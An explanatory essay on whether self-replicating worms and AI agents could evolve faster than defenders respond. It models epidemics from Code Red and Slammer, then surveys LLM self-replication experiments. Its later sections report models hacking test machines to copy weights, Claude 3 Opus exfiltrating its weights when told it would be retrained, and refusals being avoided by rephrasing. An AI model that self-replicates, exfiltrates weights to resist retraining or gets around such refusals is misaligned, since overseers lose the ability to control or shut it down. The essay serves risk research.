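# Competing self-replicators: could worms, viruses or nanobots evolve faster than people can respond?

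## The threat model and the conditions it depends on

Competing self-replicators are a proposed source of large-scale harm. They are programs that copy themselves across the internet, or machines that copy themselves in the physical world, and they compete for computers, energy or raw materials. Their copies differ slightly and pass the differences on, so natural selection makes the population better at spreading even though nobody intends it. People who take this threat model seriously suspect that such a population could change faster than defenders can counter it, much as bacteria have become resistant to one antibiotic after another.

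"Competing" means that two replicators need the same thing, such as a computer's processing time, and that one gets less of it when the other gets more. "Spontaneous" means that no one designs the improvement. Variants arise, and the ones that leave the most copies become common. "Rapid" means that the adaptation time is shorter than the response time. The adaptation time is how long a population of replicators needs to produce and spread a variant that defeats a given countermeasure. The response time is how long defenders need to detect a replicator, devise a countermeasure and deploy it widely. A population that adapts in a month is rapid if defenders need a year to respond, but not if they need a day. "Self-improvement" means that the population gets better at leaving copies over many generations (rounds of copying), even if no single copy improves.

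### From von Neumann's automata to the Morris worm

A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself and whose copies can do the same. Its host is the machine, cell or environment in which it runs and multiplies.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could replicate itself. A machine that builds other machines seems to need more complexity than they have, which would make each generation simpler than the last. Von Neumann's solution, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, assumes a reservoir with large numbers of elementary parts floating in it. Automaton A builds whatever a coded description tells it to build, and automaton B copies any description. A controller, C, has A build the machine described, has B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine, and releases it. The three together form an automaton, D. When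 D is given a description of itself, it builds another D and equips it with the same description, so the offspring can repeat the process.

The description covers only D and doesn't have to describe itself, so there is no infinite regress. A follows the description as building instructions, and B copies it as it stands. The Binghamton University lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* call it a memory that the system both translates and copies.

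The double use also explains how such a machine could evolve. Its offspring inherit changes to the description and can pass them on. Von Neumann expected most such changes to be lethal because they would damage the copying machinery. But he also considered a description of D plus an extra device, F, which D makes as a by-product. A change to the part describing F leaves the copying intact, so later generations inherit it.

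A computer virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs or files. Fred Cohen's *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984) dates the idea for the first virus experiment to 3 November 1983. His *Computer Viruses* (1987) defines a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself", so the copies may vary but don't have to. Cohen also showed that if one user's programs reach a second user, and the second user's reach a third, an infection can spread along the whole chain, provided people run what they receive.

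Worms are self-contained programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Cohen did not count them as viruses, because they move through a network without infecting other programs. Chen and Robert's *The Evolution of Viruses and Worms* credits John Shoch and Jon Hupp with coining the term "worm" at Xerox PARC in 1979. Their worms ran on idle office computers after hours, had limited lifetimes and shut down on receiving a kill signal. One still ran out of control overnight and crashed several machines.

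On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris Jr., a student at Cornell, released a worm that disabled about 6,000 computers within hours, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Chen and Robert attribute the damage to accident and programming errors. The worm kept reinfecting machines that already carried it, and the resulting slowdown revealed its presence. It spread very successfully but did not evolve, because every copy ran the program Morris had written. A worm called WANK appeared a year later and seemed to build on Morris's, but a human programmer had applied the lesson. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each target.

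A nanobot is a hypothetical molecular-scale machine. A self-replicating one would build copies of itself from surrounding material, making it closer than any computer program to the machine von Neumann imagined in a reservoir of floating parts. Engineers could want such a machine as a factory without wanting it to evolve. The historical chapter *From Idea to Reality* therefore separates "maker-replicators", an idea it traces to von Neumann, from "evo-replicators". The threat model concerns replicators that evolve, whether or not their builders intended them to.

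### When copying becomes evolution

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives what is still perhaps the most cited statement of the conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these differences. A population evolves while all three conditions hold. The conditions do not require genes or life, so any entities that reproduce, vary and pass on their traits may evolve, whatever the mechanism of inheritance. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) proposes more careful formulations, but the three-part version is enough to organise the evidence here.

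Lewontin's example from below the level of the cell is a set of experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules multiply in a test tube with a copying enzyme. Some mutants resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the descendants of one resistant molecule among a thousand would equal the rest in number after about 40 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

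Much smaller differences have the same effect over more time. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program fall into three variants: 900 of A, 99 of B and one of C. Their fitness, the average number of offspring that can themselves reproduce, is 2.0 for A, 2.1 for B and 2.2 for C. Offspring are always the same variant as their parent, and each parent disappears after copying.

| Generation | A (2.0 offspring) | B (2.1 offspring) | C (2.2 offspring) |
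|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 41.8% | 52.7% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| 150 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 91.5% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

The ratio of C to A grows by a factor of 2.2/2.0, or 1.1, in every generation. After *t* generations it is the starting ratio times 1.1 to the power *t*, and C overtakes A at generation 72. B seems to be winning for a while, but C then overtakes it too. A bigger advantage makes this happen much sooner. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one type of pollen outcompetes another by 2.7 to 1. With that ratio, C would overtake A in seven generations.

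If the population in this example starts at 1,000 and doubles every generation, it passes ten billion, more than the number of people alive, in generation 24, when C is still below 1 percent. A worm variant with a slight advantage therefore cannot take over during the first explosive spread. It can take over only if the population persists after the easy hosts are gone, with copies constantly dying out and others replacing them. In an outbreak that ends within a few dozen generations, only variants with large advantages have time to take over.

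Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin points out that it occurs between two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use, as long as one divides faster. While broth is unlimited, the slower strain becomes a smaller share of the total but still grows in number. It can vanish once broth becomes scarce.

### The argument step by step

The full argument has seven steps. They are not equally secure, and only one of them is close to a matter of logic.

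1. Copies spread. A replicator makes copies by definition. Whether each copy leaves more than one successor on average, on machines whose owners patch and clean them, is an empirical question with a different answer for each replicator.

2. Copies differ. This is empirical, and for software it is far from obvious, since computers normally copy files exactly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), an experiment on whether a language model can reproduce with heritable variation, found that it can, but that most mutations were lethal, as von Neumann had expected of his automata. A lineage that came to copy itself perfectly stopped evolving.

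3. The differences pass to the offspring. This too is empirical. If a program learns a trick on one machine but starts its offspring from the original files, the trick dies with it.

4. Hosts run short. The number of hosts is certainly finite. Whether rival replicators ever fill enough of them to get in each other's way depends on how many hosts are open to attack and how quickly defenders close them.

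5. Better copiers take over. Given heritable differences in fitness, this is arithmetic, as in the table. It is true on average and in large populations; a single superior copy can still disappear by bad luck before it multiplies. It is also nearly empty of content, because "better" just means leaving more offspring. Nothing follows about intelligence, or about harm.

6. Some improvements make later improvement easier. A variant might arise whose changes are less often lethal, or which can take over useful code from unrelated replicators. Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee that any such variant exists within reach. This step turns steady adaptation into accelerating adaptation, and only experiments and observed cases can support it.

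7. Defenders fall behind. For this the adaptation time has to stay below the response time, and not just once. Cohen proved that no general procedure can detect every possible virus, which may look like a proof that defenders must lose. But defenders do not need a perfect detector. They need to recognise the replicators actually in circulation, soon enough, and the theorem does not address how long that takes.

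The argument fails if any one of its steps fails, but self-replicators can still cause a lot of trouble in that case. The Morris worm did its damage just by copying itself, without evolving.

### Improvement on purpose

An AI system that rewrites itself to score higher, or a laboratory that uses its models to build better ones, also improves, sometimes very fast. It differs from an evolving replicator in what steers the changes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes "directed optimization" a defining condition of what it calls a self-evolving agent. This means that a signal, such as a numerical reward or a written critique, guides each modification towards better performance. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that turn its output into actions on a computer. The typical failures follow from being guided in this way. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025)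 describes agents that lose their safety training by learning from their own output, and agents that exploit loopholes in the signal they are supposed to satisfy.

Unlike training, natural selection has no target. A trait spreads because its carriers leave more copies, whether or not it is useful to anyone. A laboratory can also stop its own training run, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that there is "no single off switch" once an agent copies itself outside the infrastructure it started on. The copies then form a scattered population that nobody owns.

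Deliberate self-modification and evolution by selection can overlap. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* lists selection pressure among the signals that can guide an agent's changes. A replicator could also edit its own offspring deliberately. *Self-Replicating Language Models* calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the old theory that organisms inherit what their parents acquired, and distinguishes it from Darwinian evolution. Each change in such a population would have a purpose, but nobody would choose which lineages survive, so the population's overall direction would still be undesigned. For that reason, it probably belongs in the threat model. Such a population may also adapt faster, because a copy that can guess which changes will help does not have to wait for a helpful random error.

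### Who has stated the model

A 1990s magazine article, *Viruses Are Good for You*, described self-replicating programs that roam the network as a promising way to coordinate the world's computers.

For AI, the threat model starts from a 2023 phrase, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the threat model to July of that year and credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, then called ARC Evals. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined ARA as the ability to acquire resources, create copies and adapt to novel challenges "in the wild". The four simple agents it tested completed only the easiest of twelve relevant tasks, but the report did not rule out that the next generation of models would do better.

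"Adaptation" there means one agent coping with an obstacle. The definition does not require copies to differ or offspring to inherit anything, so an agent could meet it and never evolve. The narrower notion in *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet. That notion does not require variation or inheritance either.

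The forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (ARA), written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, applies the idea of natural selection to ARA. If renting the hardware costs a dollar an hour and an agent can earn a dollar an hour, its copies can pay for more copies, and the number grows exponentially before it levels off. Competition would then favour the more capable agents and the ones that resist shutdown. The post gives a 60 percent probability of an irreversible, gradual loss of control if AI reaches full adaptation, a figure based on feeling rather than calculation. A related scenario on the AI Alignment Forum, the *AI 2027* "Rogue Replication Timeline", forecast that self-replicating AIs would appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November.

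The most developed academic statement of the threat model is *Evolvable AI*, also from 2026, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask under what conditions AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The threat model is an ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they overstate how close such a scenario is, and in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) they answered that the stakes justify acting before anyone can be sure. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios but object that regulators cannot use it until someone turns it into measurements.

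The forum post *Adaptive agentic worms are here* applies the model to the worm that Guan and colleagues built. As its author reads the experiment, the agents gathered new information as they went, but their code and tools were meant to stay fixed. The author argues that if each copy also tried to improve itself while copying, there would be heritable variation, and Darwinian evolution would follow. One commenter put an 80 percent chance on worms of this general kind being in the wild by the end of 2027, and thought most people would laugh at them and move on.

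## How fast a self-copying program spreads

The first of the seven steps, that copies spread, is the best measured. Researchers watched two internet worms, Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003, from early in their outbreaks. The early growth of both fits an equation that epidemiologists have long used for infectious disease.

### The epidemic equation

Suppose *N* computers have the flaw that a worm exploits, and *I* of them already carry the worm. At the very beginning, when nearly all the vulnerable machines are clean, each infected host infects β others per hour. Later, some of the vulnerable machines it reaches already have the worm. Only a fraction 1 − *I*/*N* of them are still clean, so each host now causes β(1 − *I*/*N*) new infections per hour. All the infected hosts together cause

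dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N).

If the outbreak starts from I₀ infected hosts, the solution is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N/I₀ − 1)e^(−βt)).

The number of infected hosts, *I*, follows an S-shaped curve over time. While *I* is small compared with *N*, it grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2/β hours, or about 0.69/β. The infection rate peaks at βN/4 new infections per hour, when half the vulnerable hosts have the worm, then falls because uninfected hosts become harder to find.

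When a worm picks addresses at random, β is the number of addresses each copy tries per hour multiplied by the chance that an address belongs to a vulnerable machine (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, *Internet Quarantine*, 2003). So if half as many machines have the flaw, the same worm spreads half as fast.

The equation describes an average outbreak, but how fast a real one spreads depends on early luck. In 100 simulated outbreaks, a worm like Code Red infected an average of 55 percent of vulnerable machines after four hours, though in the fastest few it infected more than 80 percent.

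### Adding removal

Infected machines don't stay infected forever. Owners clean them, switch them off or disconnect them. Let γ be the rate at which this happens, so that an infection lasts 1/γ hours on average. If a cleaned machine can catch the worm again, the equation becomes

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI.

At the start, the number of infected hosts, I, changes by roughly (β − γ)I per hour, so it grows only if β exceeds γ. While uninfected hosts are plentiful, each infected host causes β new infections per hour for 1/γ hours, or β/γ in total. This ratio is the worm's fitness. If it is below one, each generation is smaller than the last. If it is above one, the worm can spread until new infections and removals balance, at N(1 − γ/β) infected hosts.

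In *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (1995), White, Kephart and Chess simulated both cases with 100 machines. When β was five times γ, the infection rose and levelled off (the formula puts the plateau at 80 machines). When β was 10 percent below γ, a few machines caught the virus and then it died out. Even a virus above the threshold can die out early by chance. If the rates are constant, a virus that starts from a single copy has a γ/β chance of dying out this way, which is one in five in the first simulation.

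Once an owner patches a machine, it cannot catch the worm again. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié model removal this way. The outbreak then uses up its susceptible hosts and ends without a plateau.

Most early computer viruses did badly by this standard. IBM, where White and his co-authors worked, had recorded infections among several hundred thousand PCs for six years. Fewer than 10 percent of the thousands of viruses for the DOS operating system ever appeared in those records. The successful ones took months or years to become widespread, partly because people mostly exchanged diskettes and programs within small circles. When sharing is local, growth can be close to linear. Worms that choose their targets from the whole internet don't have that limit.

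### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers through a flaw that had been public since 18 June 2001. The first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly. The second began spreading on the morning of 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002). The researchers monitored a block of unused addresses that made up about 1/256 of all internet addresses. Nobody had a reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that repeatedly tried them was probably infected.

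The equation fits their data best when β is 1.6 per hour. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, it predicts a peak of 2,400 new infections per minute, and the observed peak was just over 2,000. The fit is worse near the top of the curve. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, attribute this to owners who repaired or isolated their machines during the day, and to the worm's program, which stopped it spreading at midnight.

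The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. It reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted almost 75,000 infected addresses, which they regard as a minimum. Slammer probably infected fewer machines than the Code Red worm. It carried no code meant to do damage, but its traffic disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights.

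The published doubling times are 8.5 seconds for Slammer and about 37 minutes for Code Red. Both seem slightly too long. Each copy of Slammer initially infected an estimated seven hosts per minute, so 8.5 seconds is the average time a copy took to infect one host, or 1/β, where β is the infection rate. The doubling time is ln 2/β, which gives 5.9 seconds for Slammer and, with β at 1.6 per hour, 26 minutes for Code Red. This section uses the published figures because the correction makes little difference to the comparison.

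A worm that starts from one host needs about 16 doublings to reach 75,000, since 2 to the power 16 is 65,536. The Melissa virus of 1999, which spread when people opened an infected document sent by e-mail, reached 100,000 hosts in three days, according to Chen and Robert. If it started from a single machine and grew at a constant rate, it doubled about every 4.3 hours. A worm that uses a language model to work out each attack might be slower still, so the last row assumes a doubling time of three days.

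| | Doubling time | From one host to 75,000 | Growth in one hour, early on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 2 minutes 18 seconds | runs out of hosts |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 10 hours | threefold |
| Melissa | 4.3 hours | 70 hours | 17 percent |
| Hypothetical slow worm | 3 days | 49 days | 1 percent |

The slow worm makes exactly as many doublings as Slammer, but it gives defenders seven weeks in which to find and patch vulnerable machines.

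### The forecast of even faster worms

Five months before Slammer, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) argued in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that worms could spread far faster than Code Red had. In their simulation, a better-prepared worm infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. They also calculated that an attacker with enough preparation could reach almost every vulnerable server on the internet in under 30 seconds. Just after Slammer, the columnist Bradner (2003) recalled that the forecast had met with some scepticism and judged that events had more than vindicated it.

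Slammer confirmed the first figure without the preparation that the simulation assumed, but it took minutes, so it did not confirm the second figure of 30 seconds. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) concluded that 30 seconds had been a gross overestimate of the time needed. In a new simulation based on measured internet delays, a worm reached 95 percent of a million vulnerable hosts in 510 milliseconds. The simulation assumed that the worm's author already knew where all the vulnerable machines were.

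### What slows a worm down

The supply of susceptible hosts matters most, because it determines how far and how fast a worm can spread. Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001. Staniford and colleagues, who used different data than Moore's group did, fitted a β of 1.8 per hour to the July outbreak and 0.7 to the August one. Since the program was the same, they inferred that fewer than 40 percent of the vulnerable machines were left. Direct counts suggest a smaller drop. Moore and colleagues saw about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of the August outbreak, and their survey suggests that owners had patched only about a third of the machines by then.

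Hosts can also disappear for reasons unrelated to defence. The Brain virus of the 1980s spread when people started their computers from an infected diskette. It became rare once PCs came with hard disks and people seldom started them from diskettes. White and colleagues think such changes did more than anti-virus software to determine which viruses were common worldwide.

Slammer ran into a different limit, bandwidth. Each copy sent out infection attempts as fast as its host's connection allowed, and the highest rate observed was 26,000 per second. The copies soon filled the available connections and competed with each other for bandwidth. At seven infections per copy per minute, the simple equation predicts 90 percent infection in under two minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) shows that the worm's traffic followed the S-curve closely at first, then abruptly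 levelled off. By then, some networks had failed under the load, which cut off the copies inside them.

Copies also waste attempts on machines that are already infected. When 90 percent of vulnerable machines have the worm, only one in ten that a copy finds can still be infected. The first version of Code Red had this problem from the start because a programming error made every copy work through the same lists of addresses. New copies mostly retried machines that earlier ones had already infected or failed to infect.

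Finally, damage attracts attention, as it did with the Morris worm, and attention raises γ. Slammer was just as conspicuous, and within an hour many network operators were blocking its traffic. By then it had reached almost every susceptible host, so the blocking eased the load on networks but did not limit the spread. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, just identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days.

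Sometimes a virus gets more attention than its damage warrants. In early 1992, news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hard disks on 6 March. People rushed to check their computers and found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. The alarm temporarily raised the rate at which people removed viruses of all kinds.

### Fast spread without evolution

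If every infected host is equally likely to cause the next infection, the average copy is a little under ln *N* generations removed from the first, where *N* is the number of infected hosts. Slammer's average copy was therefore about 11 generations from the original after those ten minutes, and Code Red's was about 12. The longest lines of descent were perhaps 30 generations. The copying changed neither program. Chen and Robert call the copies that Code Red started on each machine exact replicas of the original, and a single filtering rule could recognise Slammer's traffic everywhere.

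Slammer's author made mistakes in the code that generated random addresses, so any one copy could reach only part of the internet. A copy without the mistakes would have had more targets, but none appeared because each copy inherited the mistakes.

Suppose two variants of a worm compete for the same hosts, with rates β₁ and γ₁ in the epidemic equation for the first and β₂ and γ₂ for the second. While hosts are plentiful, each variant grows at the rate β − γ, so the ratio of the second to the first grows at the rate (β₂ − γ₂) − (β₁ − γ₁). The speed of spread depends on how large the two growth rates are, and the speed of evolution depends on how much they differ. If all copies are identical, the difference is zero and the population does not evolve, however fast it grows.

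The variant with the advantage can change during an outbreak. Suppose variant A infects two hosts per day and owners remove it after one day on average, while variant B infects one host per day and lasts four days. A grows faster at first, by 2 − 1 = 1 per day against 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for B. Once few uninfected hosts remain, the variant with the higher ratio of infection rate to removal rate (β/γ) has the advantage, because a copy's lifetime now matters as much as its speed. The ratio is 2 for A and 4 for B, so B gradually replaces A. An outbreak like Slammer's, which is practically over in ten minutes, ends too soon for this to happen.

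A faster worm does not necessarily go through more generations. The 30-second worm that Staniford and colleagues described would have reached three million servers in only seven generations.

A rise in infections does not by itself show that a worm is evolving. Staniford and colleagues noticed that Code Red came back stronger each month and could not explain why. An evolving worm might produce this pattern, but so would an unchanging one if people kept connecting new machines with the flaw it exploited.

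Code Red improved once, when its second version removed a fault that had sent every copy to the same addresses. Moore and colleagues consider this the only change to the program, while Staniford and colleagues list two others, neither of which affected how it chose its targets. This tiny correction enormously increased the worm's fitness, but it apparently came from a programmer, a week after the first release. The copies already in circulation could not have made it, because they reproduced the fault along with the rest of the program.

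## Worms that carry or call a language model

Code Red and Slammer each had one way into a machine, so neither could infect a machine once its owner had closed that way in. A worm that can consult a language model can examine a machine that its author never anticipated, work out what software is running, try an attack, read the error message and try a different attack.

In the epidemic equation, this enlarges *N*, because a machine is susceptible if it has any weakness that the model can find and use. A patch for one flaw protects only the machines that have no other such weakness. But each attempt takes minutes or hours of computing, whereas Slammer made thousands of attempts per second, so each copy probably causes fewer infections per hour. The worm also needs hardware that can run a capable model, which most machines lack.

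### Where the model runs

A language model's weights, a long list of numbers, store what it has learned. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a worm can therefore carry such a model with it and run it on the machines it infects, or download the weights again from a public site each time. No company can then switch the model off. But the weights take up many gigabytes, and the host needs enough memory to run the model.

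A worm can also send requests over the internet to a model on a company's servers. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes replicators that steal people's login details for commercial AI services or pay for access. These copies are small, run on weak devices and can use the best models on the market. But the company handles every request and can refuse it or close the account.

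The worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 combined the two designs. It ran open-weight models on infected machines that were powerful enough and used other infected machines to extend its reach. Most hosts did not need to hold a model, and no outside company could cut off the worm's access to one.

A self-copying prompt spreads as text and carries no program. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated one in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, which they named Morris II after the 1988 worm. It spread between e-mail assistants. When an assistant looked up old messages to draft a reply, it would find the text, treat it as an instruction and include it in the reply. The recipient's assistant could then do the same, without anyone clicking anything. The text could only reach assistants that read incoming messages and wrote outgoing ones, and it ran on whatever model they already used.

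| | What a copy passes on | Whose computer runs the model | Who could stop it centrally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm that carries weights | Agent software and many gigabytes of weights | Owners of infected machines | Nobody, unless it relies on a download site |
| Worm that calls a hosted model | Agent software and login details | An AI company | The AI company |
| Self-copying prompt | Text | The provider of the assistant | The provider of the assistant |

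### Tests up to 2025

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University made the first prominent claim that language models had copied themselves. They gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, tools to operate a computer and told them to replicate. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. In one scenario, the model had to copy itself before it was shut down. In another, it had to set up its copy to make a further copy. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models often ended the conflicting programs or restarted the machine.

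The models were tested on whether they could install themselves on a computer they already controlled, so they did not have to break into anything. The same was true in the group's second paper, from March 2025, in which a smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) succeeded in 70 percent of attempts.

RepliBench, published in April 2025, tested more of the process, but in separate pieces. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it running there for long periods. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models were good at renting computers from cloud providers and bad at installing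 copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI, the UK institute behind the tests, cautioned that a model that passed every task might still fail to carry out the whole process. For example, if a process has five steps and each works 80 percent of the time, all five will work in only 33 percent of attempts.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the steps in May 2026 in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Its researchers gave an agent on one machine a single prompt telling it to break into a second machine and install a working model there, along with the software that turns the model into an agent. The second machine ran a small web application that the researchers had written with one deliberate flaw. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

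| Model | Weights it copied | Success, refusals left out | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

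The 81 percent success rate for Opus 4.6 is the figure most likely to mislead. Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so Opus could not copy itself and instead installed a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Any attack by that model on another machine would have depended on its own abilities, and its success rate was 19 percent. The 33 percent achieved by Qwen3.6-27B matters more for the threat model, because it installed copies of itself that could do what it had done.

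The difference between the good and bad models came after they broke in. Opus 4, from May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, took control in 35 of 36 runs and got 29 copies working. The improvement in those nine months was entirely in moving the weights and getting a model to run on the new machine. Qwen3.6-27B took control in 28 runs, transferred the weights in 27 and had a working copy in 16. Many of the late failures had mundane causes, such as transfers timing out or agents exceeding the amount of text they could handle at once.

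Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. After Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself on a new machine, the researchers saved that machine's state and used it to start attacks on another. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 9 percent of attempts at the second step and 6 percent at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, the chance of completing all three steps would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand.

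Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain with no human intervention after the first prompt, though the researchers had given each machine the address of the next target in advance. It started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, using a different kind of flaw each time. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each.

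Suppose each attempt takes 54 minutes and one in three succeeds, as in the main experiment. With unlimited targets and no removals, the population would grow by a third every 54 minutes and double about every 2.2 hours. That is slower than Code Red but faster than Melissa. But targets are far from unlimited. A copy needs about three attempts per offspring, so the population will shrink unless each copy finds, on average, at least three suitable machines before someone removes it. Each machine has to be reachable, weakly protected and equipped with the graphics processors (GPUs) that large models run on. Palisade regards finding such machines as the likely main bottleneck, but did not test that step.

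The targets were also easier to attack than real ones. They had no web application firewalls, no intrusion detection and no limits on request rates. Each application stored the login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need more steps to get from the application to the machine.

### Told to replicate

The agents in all these experiments copied themselves because someone had asked them to. Less evidence exists about whether models would do it unprompted. Palisade's review of earlier work cites a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they had control of a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. It also cites tests in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained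 to comply with harmful requests. Without this training, the rate was 0.5 percent. But in AISI's evaluations, no model tried to replicate spontaneously, even as measured ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

The question matters less for a worm because the person who releases it can include the instruction in the prompt, and the copies pass the prompt on. In the chain across three continents, each copy forwarded the original prompt to the next. Qwen3.5-122B did refuse in 62 percent of its first-step runs, and GPT-5.4 in 56 percent. But the Qwen refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing.

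### A week on a test network

Guan and colleagues tested their worm for longer and on a more varied network. Its 33 hosts included Linux and Windows machines and "internet of things" devices (everyday equipment with a network connection), with weaknesses that are common in company networks. In 15 independent runs of seven days each, the worm reached an average of 20.4 hosts, or 62 percent of the network.

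That is about 4.3 doublings from a single host. At a constant rate, the worm would have doubled every 39 hours over the week, though it probably grew faster at first.

*Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a report by the consultancy Forrester, gives a higher figure, 73.8 percent, as the worm's overall rate of successful exploitation. The share of hosts infected was 62 percent. The overall rate is also higher than the rates Forrester reports for catalogued flaws in particular products (52 percent) and for more general types of weakness (55 percent), so it cannot be an average of the two. Perhaps it includes a third category, or counts only weaknesses that the worm had already identified. Either way, it does not measure how much of a network such a worm would take over.

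The paper argues that infections cost the attacker nothing, because the worm runs on stolen computing power. That is true of money, but infections also take time and make the worm easier to notice, since it has to keep powerful machines busy and many of its attacks fail. As Forrester notes, security software could detect the failed attempts.

The network also made it easier for a worm to spread because it included machines that could run the model and that the other machines could reach. Such machines are a small minority on the internet as a whole, so a worm's spread there would depend partly on how much hardware its model needs.

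### Television boxes

On 12 October 2026, a team at Anthropic published three tests of this question. The team looked at cheap household devices, which usually have poor security. Many streaming boxes also have no manufacturer that fixes their security problems.

To find out whether such devices can run a model, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about 55 dollars each and connected them on a local network. They divided Gemma4-26B, a model with about 25 billion parameters, among the boxes so that each did part of the calculation. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 20-word sentence would take about a minute. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news article on the tests, the researchers divided the model by hand, so no agent had to work out how to do it.

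In the next test, an agent using Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to install Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of similar size. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, from small developer boards to Macs and server processors. This ability to adapt may be the most useful thing a small model could contribute to a worm, because conventional malware usually needs its author to prepare for each type of device. But because Qwen installed a different model, the test measured skill at installation and did not produce copies of Qwen.

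In the last test, which was about spreading, the researchers set up eight simulated Android devices in an isolated part of Google's cloud and started an agent on one of them. The agent had to find the next device, transfer the files, get a model running there and continue. When GLM-5.2 directed it, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. Smaller models could ask a larger one for help but did not make meaningful use of that option.

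Two things made this test much easier for the worm than a real outbreak would be. First, the devices had no password protection, so getting in took hardly any hacking. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* calls the result a best case for the worm. Second, GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server throughout. The model it installed on the devices was again Llama 3.1 8B. The worm therefore depended on a model running elsewhere, and switching off that one server would have stopped every copy.

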